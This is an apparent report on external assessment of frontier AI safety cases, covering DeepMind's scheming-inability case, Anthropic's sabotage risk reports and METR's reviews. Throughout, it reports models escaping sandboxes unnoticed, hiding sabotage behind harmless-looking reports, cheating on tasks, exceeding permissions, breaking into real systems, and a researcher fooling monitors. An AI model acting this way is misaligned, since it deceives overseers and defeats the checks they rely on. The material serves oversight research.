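DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, or until about September 2025. A longer period would have been hard to justify, because customers want the abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold. An agent that understands its own situation can work with less supervision. Stealth draws on planning and on a grasp of what other people know, which are also useful in negotiation and teaching. Barrett and colleagues point out that, while the safety case is in force, the developer is trying to build the capabilities that would invalidate it.

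In Anthropic's reports, the argument narrowed over about a year, as its models improved, from what a model could do to what it could do without anyone noticing. The *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4, could still argue that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks of any kind and weak at deception. It did not consider these points sufficient on their own, so it also analyzed the main routes to sabotage. By early 2026, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 separately claimed that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. In August, the leading claim was that models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.

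Much of the August report depends on that claim. Anthropic has seen no severe hidden misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is none. That inference is reasonable only if a misaligned model would have shown detectable signs. The report lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears.

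AISI's December results give some reason to doubt the claim. Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, states that in the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards and asked for the behaviour, so the result measures what the model can do on request. That is the relevant measure for an inability argument, and this ability has increased a good deal within a few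 model generations.

Once a model can cause the harm, its developer needs a different argument. The developer can try to show that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model even if it tried, which researchers call a control argument. Or the developer can address the question DeepMind avoided and try to show that the model wouldn't attempt the harm.

### Evidence from reasoning, internals and training

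Developers offer three other kinds of evidence about a model's goals, and they differ in how much they rely on the model's cooperation.

Visible reasoning depends most on the model, since the model writes it, but it has been very useful. Apollo Research (2026) describes it as a primary way to detect evaluation awareness, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested. It can also expose dishonesty that someone reading only the model's report to the user would miss. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview a history of sabotage to continue. In 65% of the cases in which the model continued, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work to the user as harmless. The figure for two earlier Claude models was 5–8%.

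This source of evidence is getting weaker. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning could also make plans that don't appear in its written reasoning. Recent models are better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this unprompted. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties oversight depends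 on were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

Internal probes rely less on the model's cooperation because they read its activations rather than its words. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in those activations, such as the one that usually accompanies a false statement. Anthropic's researchers used internal analysis to conclude that Mythos 5 was aware, while carrying out some of its reckless actions, that they were transgressive. They could not have established this from its behaviour alone. But probes have to learn from examples, and although true and false statements are easy to collect, nobody has a collection of frontier models with confirmed hidden aims. Researchers have to create misaligned models on purpose and hope that naturally misaligned ones look similar inside. Interpretability tools also still miss too much for a safety case to rely on their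 finding no problem.

Checking training history requires no cooperation from the model, because the records describe what the developer did. An assessor can check whether training ever rewarded a model for deceiving its graders. This evidence is less direct, since a model may learn something that nobody meant to reward. Anthropic's August report argues partly from experience. Earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe misalignment, and when researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was not subtle. The argument from earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, so it depends on the claim about covert capabilities. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic has also become less confident in the argument from deliberate training since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

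Anthropic also argues that a model set on causing harm would probably have to try several times, and that the company's monitors would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had a 30% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts would be 97%. But that calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and a model that could tell which of its activities were monitored would make all ten where it was not monitored.

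Evidence from real use has so far changed Anthropic's risk assessment more than any of these. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations were informative largely because they had accidentally stopped being simulations.

### The case for worrying about mistakes first

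Some safety engineers make a good argument that this attention to goals is misplaced. If a company accepts a million AI-written code changes a year and one in every 100,000 contains a dangerous mistake, it will get ten dangerous mistakes a year even from a model with no harmful goals. Barrett and colleagues conclude that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment. Mistakes are certain to happen, whereas researchers only infer from experiments that a frontier model might scheme outside a test.

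The known incidents also look more like recklessness than plotting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. The models dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and continued with the task, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Many precautions also work whether the harm would be accidental or deliberate. For example, an agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete them in either case.

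Motive is also hard to establish after the event. A model that approves a faulty program may have missed the fault or chosen to ignore it, and the program is the same in either case. Anthropic's alignment researchers acknowledge this problem in their own audits, and add that even if a model never mentions a test, that is far from enough to rule out a subtler awareness of being tested.

An assessor could therefore reasonably start with mistakes and rank them above scheming as a likely cause of harm in the near future. But the assessor can't leave the model's goals until later, because they affect the evidence about everything else. Suppose reviewers check a random tenth of the million code changes. If the ten dangerous changes are honest mistakes, on average one of them will be in the checked tenth, and over several years the reviewers will get a fair estimate of how common such mistakes are.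 If the model makes the dangerous changes deliberately and can tell which changes will be checked, it can put all ten in the other nine-tenths, and the reviewers will report a rate of zero. Before relying on a measured error rate, the assessor needs some reason to believe that the model couldn't tell which changes would be checked, or wouldn't have used that knowledge to avoid detection.

When a test catches bad behaviour, the assessor can avoid some of the argument about the model's motive. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Under that recommendation, the malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted counts against the model whether or not it believed the maintainer was real.

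## What outside reviewers found when they assessed frontier developers

Outside reviewers have been trying out the assessor's role on frontier AI developers since 2025. Six people examined Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, using little beyond published documents. METR, one of the organisations that investigated the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to confidential material. In a separate exercise, it assessed four developers at once. None of these reviewers could stop a developer from using or releasing a model.

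### Google DeepMind's safety case, read from outside

Google DeepMind had argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, gives six reviewers' verdict on that argument. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

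The team used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and examining safety cases. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers therefore spend much of their time looking for such doubts, called defeaters. This team went further and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

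The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model or had published it only as research. The safety case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The main claim was broader in the diagram than in the text. According to the diagram, the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, whereas the text mostly discussed harm through scheming. If a misaligned model crashed a payment system through an honest coding error, that would disprove the claim in the diagram but not the narrower one in the text.

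The reviewers next tried to build a system model, because Google DeepMind had not published one. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and a large cloud business. An assessor would want much stronger evidence for deployment across Google, because a bad change could reach billions of people.

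The team then worked out its own risk pathways, the ways the model might cause severe harm, so that the developer's list would not limit its thinking. Some lead directly to harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. In others, today's model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. The weakening need not be deliberate, since staff may come to rely too much on AI. A safety case that covers one model at a time can easily miss this kind of harm.

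Barrett and colleagues also judged how critical the system was, using three questions from car safety: how severe the harm could be, how often people would be exposed to it, and whether anyone could control the situation. The harm was severe by definition, exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, and it was uncertain whether anyone could control the situation. They concluded that the safety case needed rigorous evidence.

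Two reviewers looked for defeaters by each questioning every step in one branch of the argument, then criticising each other's work. The most important one challenged the premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change passed through ordinary controls without a skilled saboteur behind it.

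Neither example involved a misaligned AI, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. But both undermine the claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs. A misaligned model could submit a harmful change that looked like an honest mistake, and access to the right system would matter more than exceptional stealth.

### Why the test results gave only weak support

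The reviewers weighed Google DeepMind's test results by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The answer depends on the exact claim, as some invented figures show. Suppose an assessor is initially 50% confident that a model lacks top-level stealth. A model without this ability fails the stealth tests 95% of the time, and a model that can use it on these tasks fails 10% of the time. A failure then raises the assessor's confidence to about 90%.

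But a model capable of stealth might not show it in the tests, because in real work it would have better tools, more background information or a stronger reason to hide something. If models capable of stealth failed the tests 50% of the time for these reasons, the same result would raise the assessor's confidence to only about 66%.

Barrett and colleagues used verbal categories instead of publishing figures of this kind, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top-level stealth on the test tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. The two people who did this work found it a useful discipline but made little direct use of the results.

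Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment.

- The tests could not support the claim. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, the situational awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested.
- The argument relied too heavily on human oversight. AI systems work faster than employees, can repeat the same mistake in many places, and may produce more than people can read. Reviewers also get tired, ignore frequent alarms and defer to machines.
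- The safety case covered only the product. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation develops and manages a product, because tests of the finished item are not enough.

Google DeepMind could fairly reply that the reviewers judged a research paper by the standards of a deployment decision. Its engineers may also have had an unpublished hazard log or system model, and the reviewers acknowledged that they could not tell. The reviewers praised the company for setting out its argument more clearly than most developers do, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

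It is also unclear how much the method contributed. Bloomfield, one of its creators, was on the team, and nobody compared its results with those of another method. After a week studying the method, all six reviewers read the safety case individually before the structured work began. Between them, they noticed many of the problems then, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. With closer contact, the team could have sent the safety case back after that reading and asked for the missing documents before spending months on it.

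### Anthropic's risk reports, with confidential access

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic gave it unredacted text and drafts of internal reviews, and Anthropic staff answered questions in a shared chat channel. METR graded the main claims on how adequately Anthropic presented the evidence, how rigorous the reasoning was, and whether METR agreed. It could label a problem minor, significant or critical, where "critical" meant serious enough to make METR dispute the report's conclusion. In three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, METR found no critical problems and agreed each time that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. It had more doubts about how Anthropic had reached those conclusions.

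METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of facts it wanted to rely on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and that training had not penalised it for writing down misaligned thoughts.

Anthropic at first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company checked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the published report could not have found this mistake, which mattered because Anthropic's argument depended partly on how hard it would be for the model to hide incriminating thoughts.

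METR also disputed an inference about reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in a scoring system to get high marks without doing the task properly. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the reward hacks it caught, which could have taught the model to hide them. In that case, Anthropic reasoned, mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning should have fallen faster than hacks in its code, but the two fell at the same rate. METR considered this weak evidence because nobody knew what rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide its hacks. It still thought hidden misalignment was unlikely, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

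METR also had to trust Anthropic's estimate of how much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4. The estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in capability, but METR could not verify it. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

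The main dispute in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) was over Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment. Anthropic claimed the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests. METR marked itself "uncertain". It expected the model to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial, and thought the results provided little evidence unless Anthropic measured how that recognition affected the model's behaviour.

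METR's own tests added to the doubt. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found that the model cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its testing software and how it detected cheating. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR considered such behaviour weak evidence that the model had some misaligned goals, but not a strong sign of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic's alignment tests had also missed some low-severity misbehaviour, and METR thought they could have missed other kinds.

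### A survey of 16 employees

Both of METR's 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6 criticised a survey of Anthropic staff. The company had previously used tests to show that its models could not automate AI research, but Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of them for the results to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey. It reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding could make it a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

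The original answers were less reassuring, with three people saying it was likely and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It had not singled out the employees who gave reassuring answers for follow-up. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so it should not have counted that person as a "no".

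METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes further problems with Anthropic's employee survey. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance of the model automating entry-level research, which would hardly justify calling the risk "very low". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

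METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction, progress might accelerate enough to cause the dangers Anthropic was worried about. An accurate "no" from all 16 employees would not rule this out.

METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own test results and because, after months of public use, nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. A rail assessor, who judges whether the developer's argument is adequate, would have had to record a failure even though the conclusion was probably correct.

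Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's comments. The published October 2025 review listed three significant issues, down from six in an earlier version. For the March review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after a revision, but it recommends that readers use its review of the original text.

METR also suggested improvements, such as expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. Rail rules forbid assessors from giving such advice. The advice was probably worth giving in a new field with few experts, but someone other than METR should check whether the changes work.

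### Four developers assessed together

METR's other trial was an entity-based assessment, which periodically examines a whole developer and its models instead of one model before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

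METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and summarised the results in its *Progress Report* (2026).

To assess the agents' capabilities, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

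When assessing agents' motives, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment and collected incidents from the companies, public reports and its own tests. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

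To assess AI agents' opportunity to misbehave, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, which would have exposed the plan almost immediately. The leading models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR judged that it would be very hard for them to do the same.

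METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months.

An assessor can learn some things only from developers, and the evidence about written reasoning is an example. The companies' descriptions of their models' designs showed that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look readable. But training can affect reasoning unintentionally, as Anthropic had found when METR questioned it the year before, so METR's judgement still rested partly on trust. That judgement may no longer apply to the newest models, because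 the models that the UK AI Security Institute tested by December could do far more without written reasoning.

METR was unusually candid about the exercise's limits. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. All four named companies stayed, but under that rule a reassuring report could mean either that the industry was doing well or that the worst performer had left. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details about themselves, and METR told readers only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

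The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But METR depends on good relations with them and admitted that this had affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A customer or regulator deciding which developer needed closer attention would have wanted those comparisons.

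METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not appear to have published a second multi-company report by early December. It did publish a much more detailed assessment of Anthropic.

### More access, but more redaction

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members. They have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

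Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report were based on different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also drew on extensive confidential data. That review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

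The public could see less of the evidence behind this judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its broadest conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

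Britain's nuclear regulator also relies on secret material, but it has legal powers and an established set of principles for judging what it sees. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that AI has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI systems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing when companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could check. On this view, researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it before they can agree on standards, and giving one trusted team private access does not allow that.

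Others doubt that METR is independent enough for the role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. But METR says AI companies have given it access to models and free usage, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

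Gyges is right about authority, because METR works through voluntary agreements. The evidence on independence is more mixed. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but in May 2026 METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared, and a veto would have been embarrassing. Outsiders have a much harder time noticing when an assessor softens its criticism to preserve a relationship, which METR admits happened in its four-company report.

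### Faults that reading could and could not find

The trials show what reviewers had to do to find particular faults, but they are not a controlled comparison of methods because they involved different companies, models and questions.

| Fault | Developer | How reviewers found it |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" had no definition | Google DeepMind | Reading the safety case |
| One ordinary mistake can cause enormous losses without stealth | Google DeepMind | Comparing the argument with public accident records |
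| Five of 16 employees first gave less reassuring answers | Anthropic | Comparing two of the company's published documents |
| The survey's lowest answer covered any chance below 50% | Anthropic | Obtaining the survey questions |
| Training may have put pressure on written reasoning | Anthropic | Asking for details, which led the company to investigate |
| Opus 4.6 cheated on programming tasks | Anthropic | Running independent tests |
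| A skilled person could disable or fool the monitors | Anthropic | Working inside the company |

Reviewers found undefined terms, missing steps and conclusions stronger than the evidence by reading carefully. This took little effort, since the team reviewing Google DeepMind noticed many of the problems on a first reading. Any developer that publishes a safety case can get this kind of criticism without revealing secrets, and could get much of it earlier by asking an experienced colleague to look for flaws in the draft.

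Reviewers cannot tell whether a factual statement is true just by reading it. In March, an Anthropic experiment worried METR because it suggested that Opus 4.6 was good at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

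Good access also does not help with subjects the assessor does not examine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report and said it lacked expertise in those fields. To find the gap, an assessor would have had to confirm that the filters were running on every route into the model.

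In its March review, METR also drew some reassurance from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. Anthropic did not yet know that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January. Anthropic found the case after staff assembling records for METR in August came across test transcripts that an earlier search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, although METR had recommended in March that important reviews use several different models and, ideally, human checks.

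## Proposals for a different assessor role

The organisations that have reviewed frontier developers so far largely worked out their role as they went along, and none could hold back a model. Other researchers have tried to define the assessor's role in advance. The four roles they propose differ in what the developer hands over, what question the assessor answers and what happens if the answer is unfavourable.

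### Reviewing the developer's argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the role closest to that of a nuclear inspector. The developer writes a safety case, a reviewer examines it, and someone with authority over the model then decides whether to deploy it. The reviewer may be a separate team inside the company, an outside organisation or a regulator. A regulator can also make the deployment decision, but where no law requires approval, the company's leaders make it.

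The safety case has four parts, and the reviewer has a different task for each.

- Scope. The developer describes the model, its safeguards and the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer checks that the assumptions are reasonable.
- Objectives. The developer states what would count as safe enough, for instance a chance below one in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. If the developer chose the objective, the reviewer judges that choice too.
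- Arguments. The reviewer checks whether the claims, if true, would show that the model meets the objective.
- Evidence. The reviewer judges how well the evidence supports the claims and repeats some of the tests.

The safety case's scope partly makes up for the lack of a fixed design. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, plus a certain amount of further training, and must write a new safety case once the model goes beyond those limits. A reviewer can check how much computation the extra training used, but that figure is a poor guide to what the model learned, because a short round of training can teach a specific, dangerous skill.

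A reviewer needs expertise in both AI and risk, enough time, the power to demand information and access to the model. Few candidates have all of these. An ethics board may be more independent than a company's safety team but know much less about its models. Buhl and colleagues regard outside review as a goal for a mature system and think developers can start without it. They recommend that developers commit to not deploying any future generation of models until a safety case has passed internal review. The company would therefore keep the power to stop a model at first.

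### An opposing case for danger

An evaluator who reads only the developer's safety case may not notice what it leaves out. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The paper compares this to putting the AI system on trial. The two sides would exchange arguments several times and meet in person, as experts do at the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration. The evaluator would weigh both cases before deciding. Regulators would fund the experts, so that at least as much skilled effort went into the risk case as into the safety case.

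Suppose a developer argues that its programming agent is safe because an employee approves every change. A reviewer might confirm that the approval step exists, but someone writing a risk case has more reason to check how long approvals take, and might find that employees approve 1,000-line changes within ten seconds.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York object that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, have already reviewed and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer's group wants both. The second point weakens the first, because the Ministry's rejection of Haddon-Cave's in-house replacement for safety cases is little evidence against an additional document written by outsiders. The York group's complaint that the proposal lacks detail is fairer. The proposal doesn't specify who would choose the experts,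 what confidential material they would see or how the evaluator would settle a disputed fact.

The closest thing to a trial is the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, in which the six reviewers wrote counter-cases against deployment. They found serious gaps, but Google DeepMind did not have to answer them before deploying the model. The review provides some evidence that an opposing case exposes weaknesses, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions about AI.

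Clymer's group also proposes that auditors monitor the system after approval and revoke its certification if new evidence undermines the safety case. This would give auditors the power to stop a model only if developers needed a certificate to operate, and in Europe and the United States they don't need one to release a frontier model.

### Checking whether a company keeps its promises

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for managing severe risks. It might commit the company to testing each model for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes an assessor who checks whether the company follows its framework. By May 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

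The reviewer's access determines what they can establish. Organisation charts and board minutes might show that a company has a testing team, and internal reports might show that the team has a procedure. The reviewer needs to interview staff or watch them work to find out whether they follow the procedure. Checking whether the safeguards function requires system logs and the ability to run tests.

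Promises in a framework are often too vague to check, so the company or a professional services firm first translates them into controls, meaning specific measures that are either in place or not. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a safety case accurate after deployment. Controls might include naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats it covers every quarter and holding a meeting after every release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls.

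A reviewer who tests only a random sample of a company's controls can easily miss failures. If five of 100 controls do not work, a reviewer who tests 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one control is broken, the chance is 20%. The reviewer should therefore test the most important controls every time and sample the rest.

This kind of check suits faults like the missing bioweapon filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because an assessor doesn't need a theory of how models behave to tell whether a filter is switched on.

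The main weakness is that a company can pass by keeping inadequate promises. If its framework requires only a meeting before each release, holding the meeting is enough. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep risk low, and leave adequacy to a separate review. Some promises are also impossible to break. Anthropic's 2025 framework said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, so it could comply without consulting anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend naming the conditions that would trigger a consultation.

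One proposal is to pair a Big Four accounting firm with an organisation that evaluates AI models. Accountants are used to compliance work and confidential records but know little about frontier AI, and the evaluators have the opposite strengths. Either may struggle to get frank answers from employees who fear retaliation or whose pay depends on a successful launch.

A bad result would not necessarily delay anything. Even under the most demanding option Homewood and colleagues recommend, the company delays certain actions only until it complies in "key areas". The company chooses those areas and actions beforehand and can decide which of the reviewer's findings it accepts. A rail developer, by contrast, must justify any disagreement with its assessor.

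### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a broader role, in which an auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security and also judge its practices against outside standards. The auditor would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

The main reason given for auditing a company as a whole is that one sound part can give a false impression of the rest. Suppose a model's public interface blocks every dangerous request in testing, but the company keeps the model's weights on a poorly protected internal server. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the interface's safeguards. The auditor therefore examines the company's models, software, computing hardware and decision-making.

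Hardware records could also reveal activities that a company has not mentioned. If its chips could have performed 100 units of computation in a year and its logs account for 70, the auditor can ask about the other 30. The chips may have been idle, or they may have been training an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and acknowledge that it is technically difficult.

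They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its programming interface, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
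| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety cases, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
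| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The two later dates were based on the assumption that major investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

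Levels like these would help readers compare assessments, because a finding of "no evidence of danger" means much more after two years with full access than after three weeks with a programming interface. The level describes confidence in the finding, so an AAL-3 audit could also establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. METR's current access to Anthropic, which is close to an employee's, goes well beyond AAL-1 on the subjects METR covers. An AAL-3 auditor would also use logs and hardware records to check figures that METR has had to take on trust, such as the amount of computation used for Claude Opus 4.

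An auditor would state the conditions on which the audit's conclusions depend, such as the model version and its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want certification to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of these conditions changes materially. They concede that there is no agreed definition of a material change in an AI model, so the auditor would face the same difficulty as a rail developer deciding whether an update is significant.

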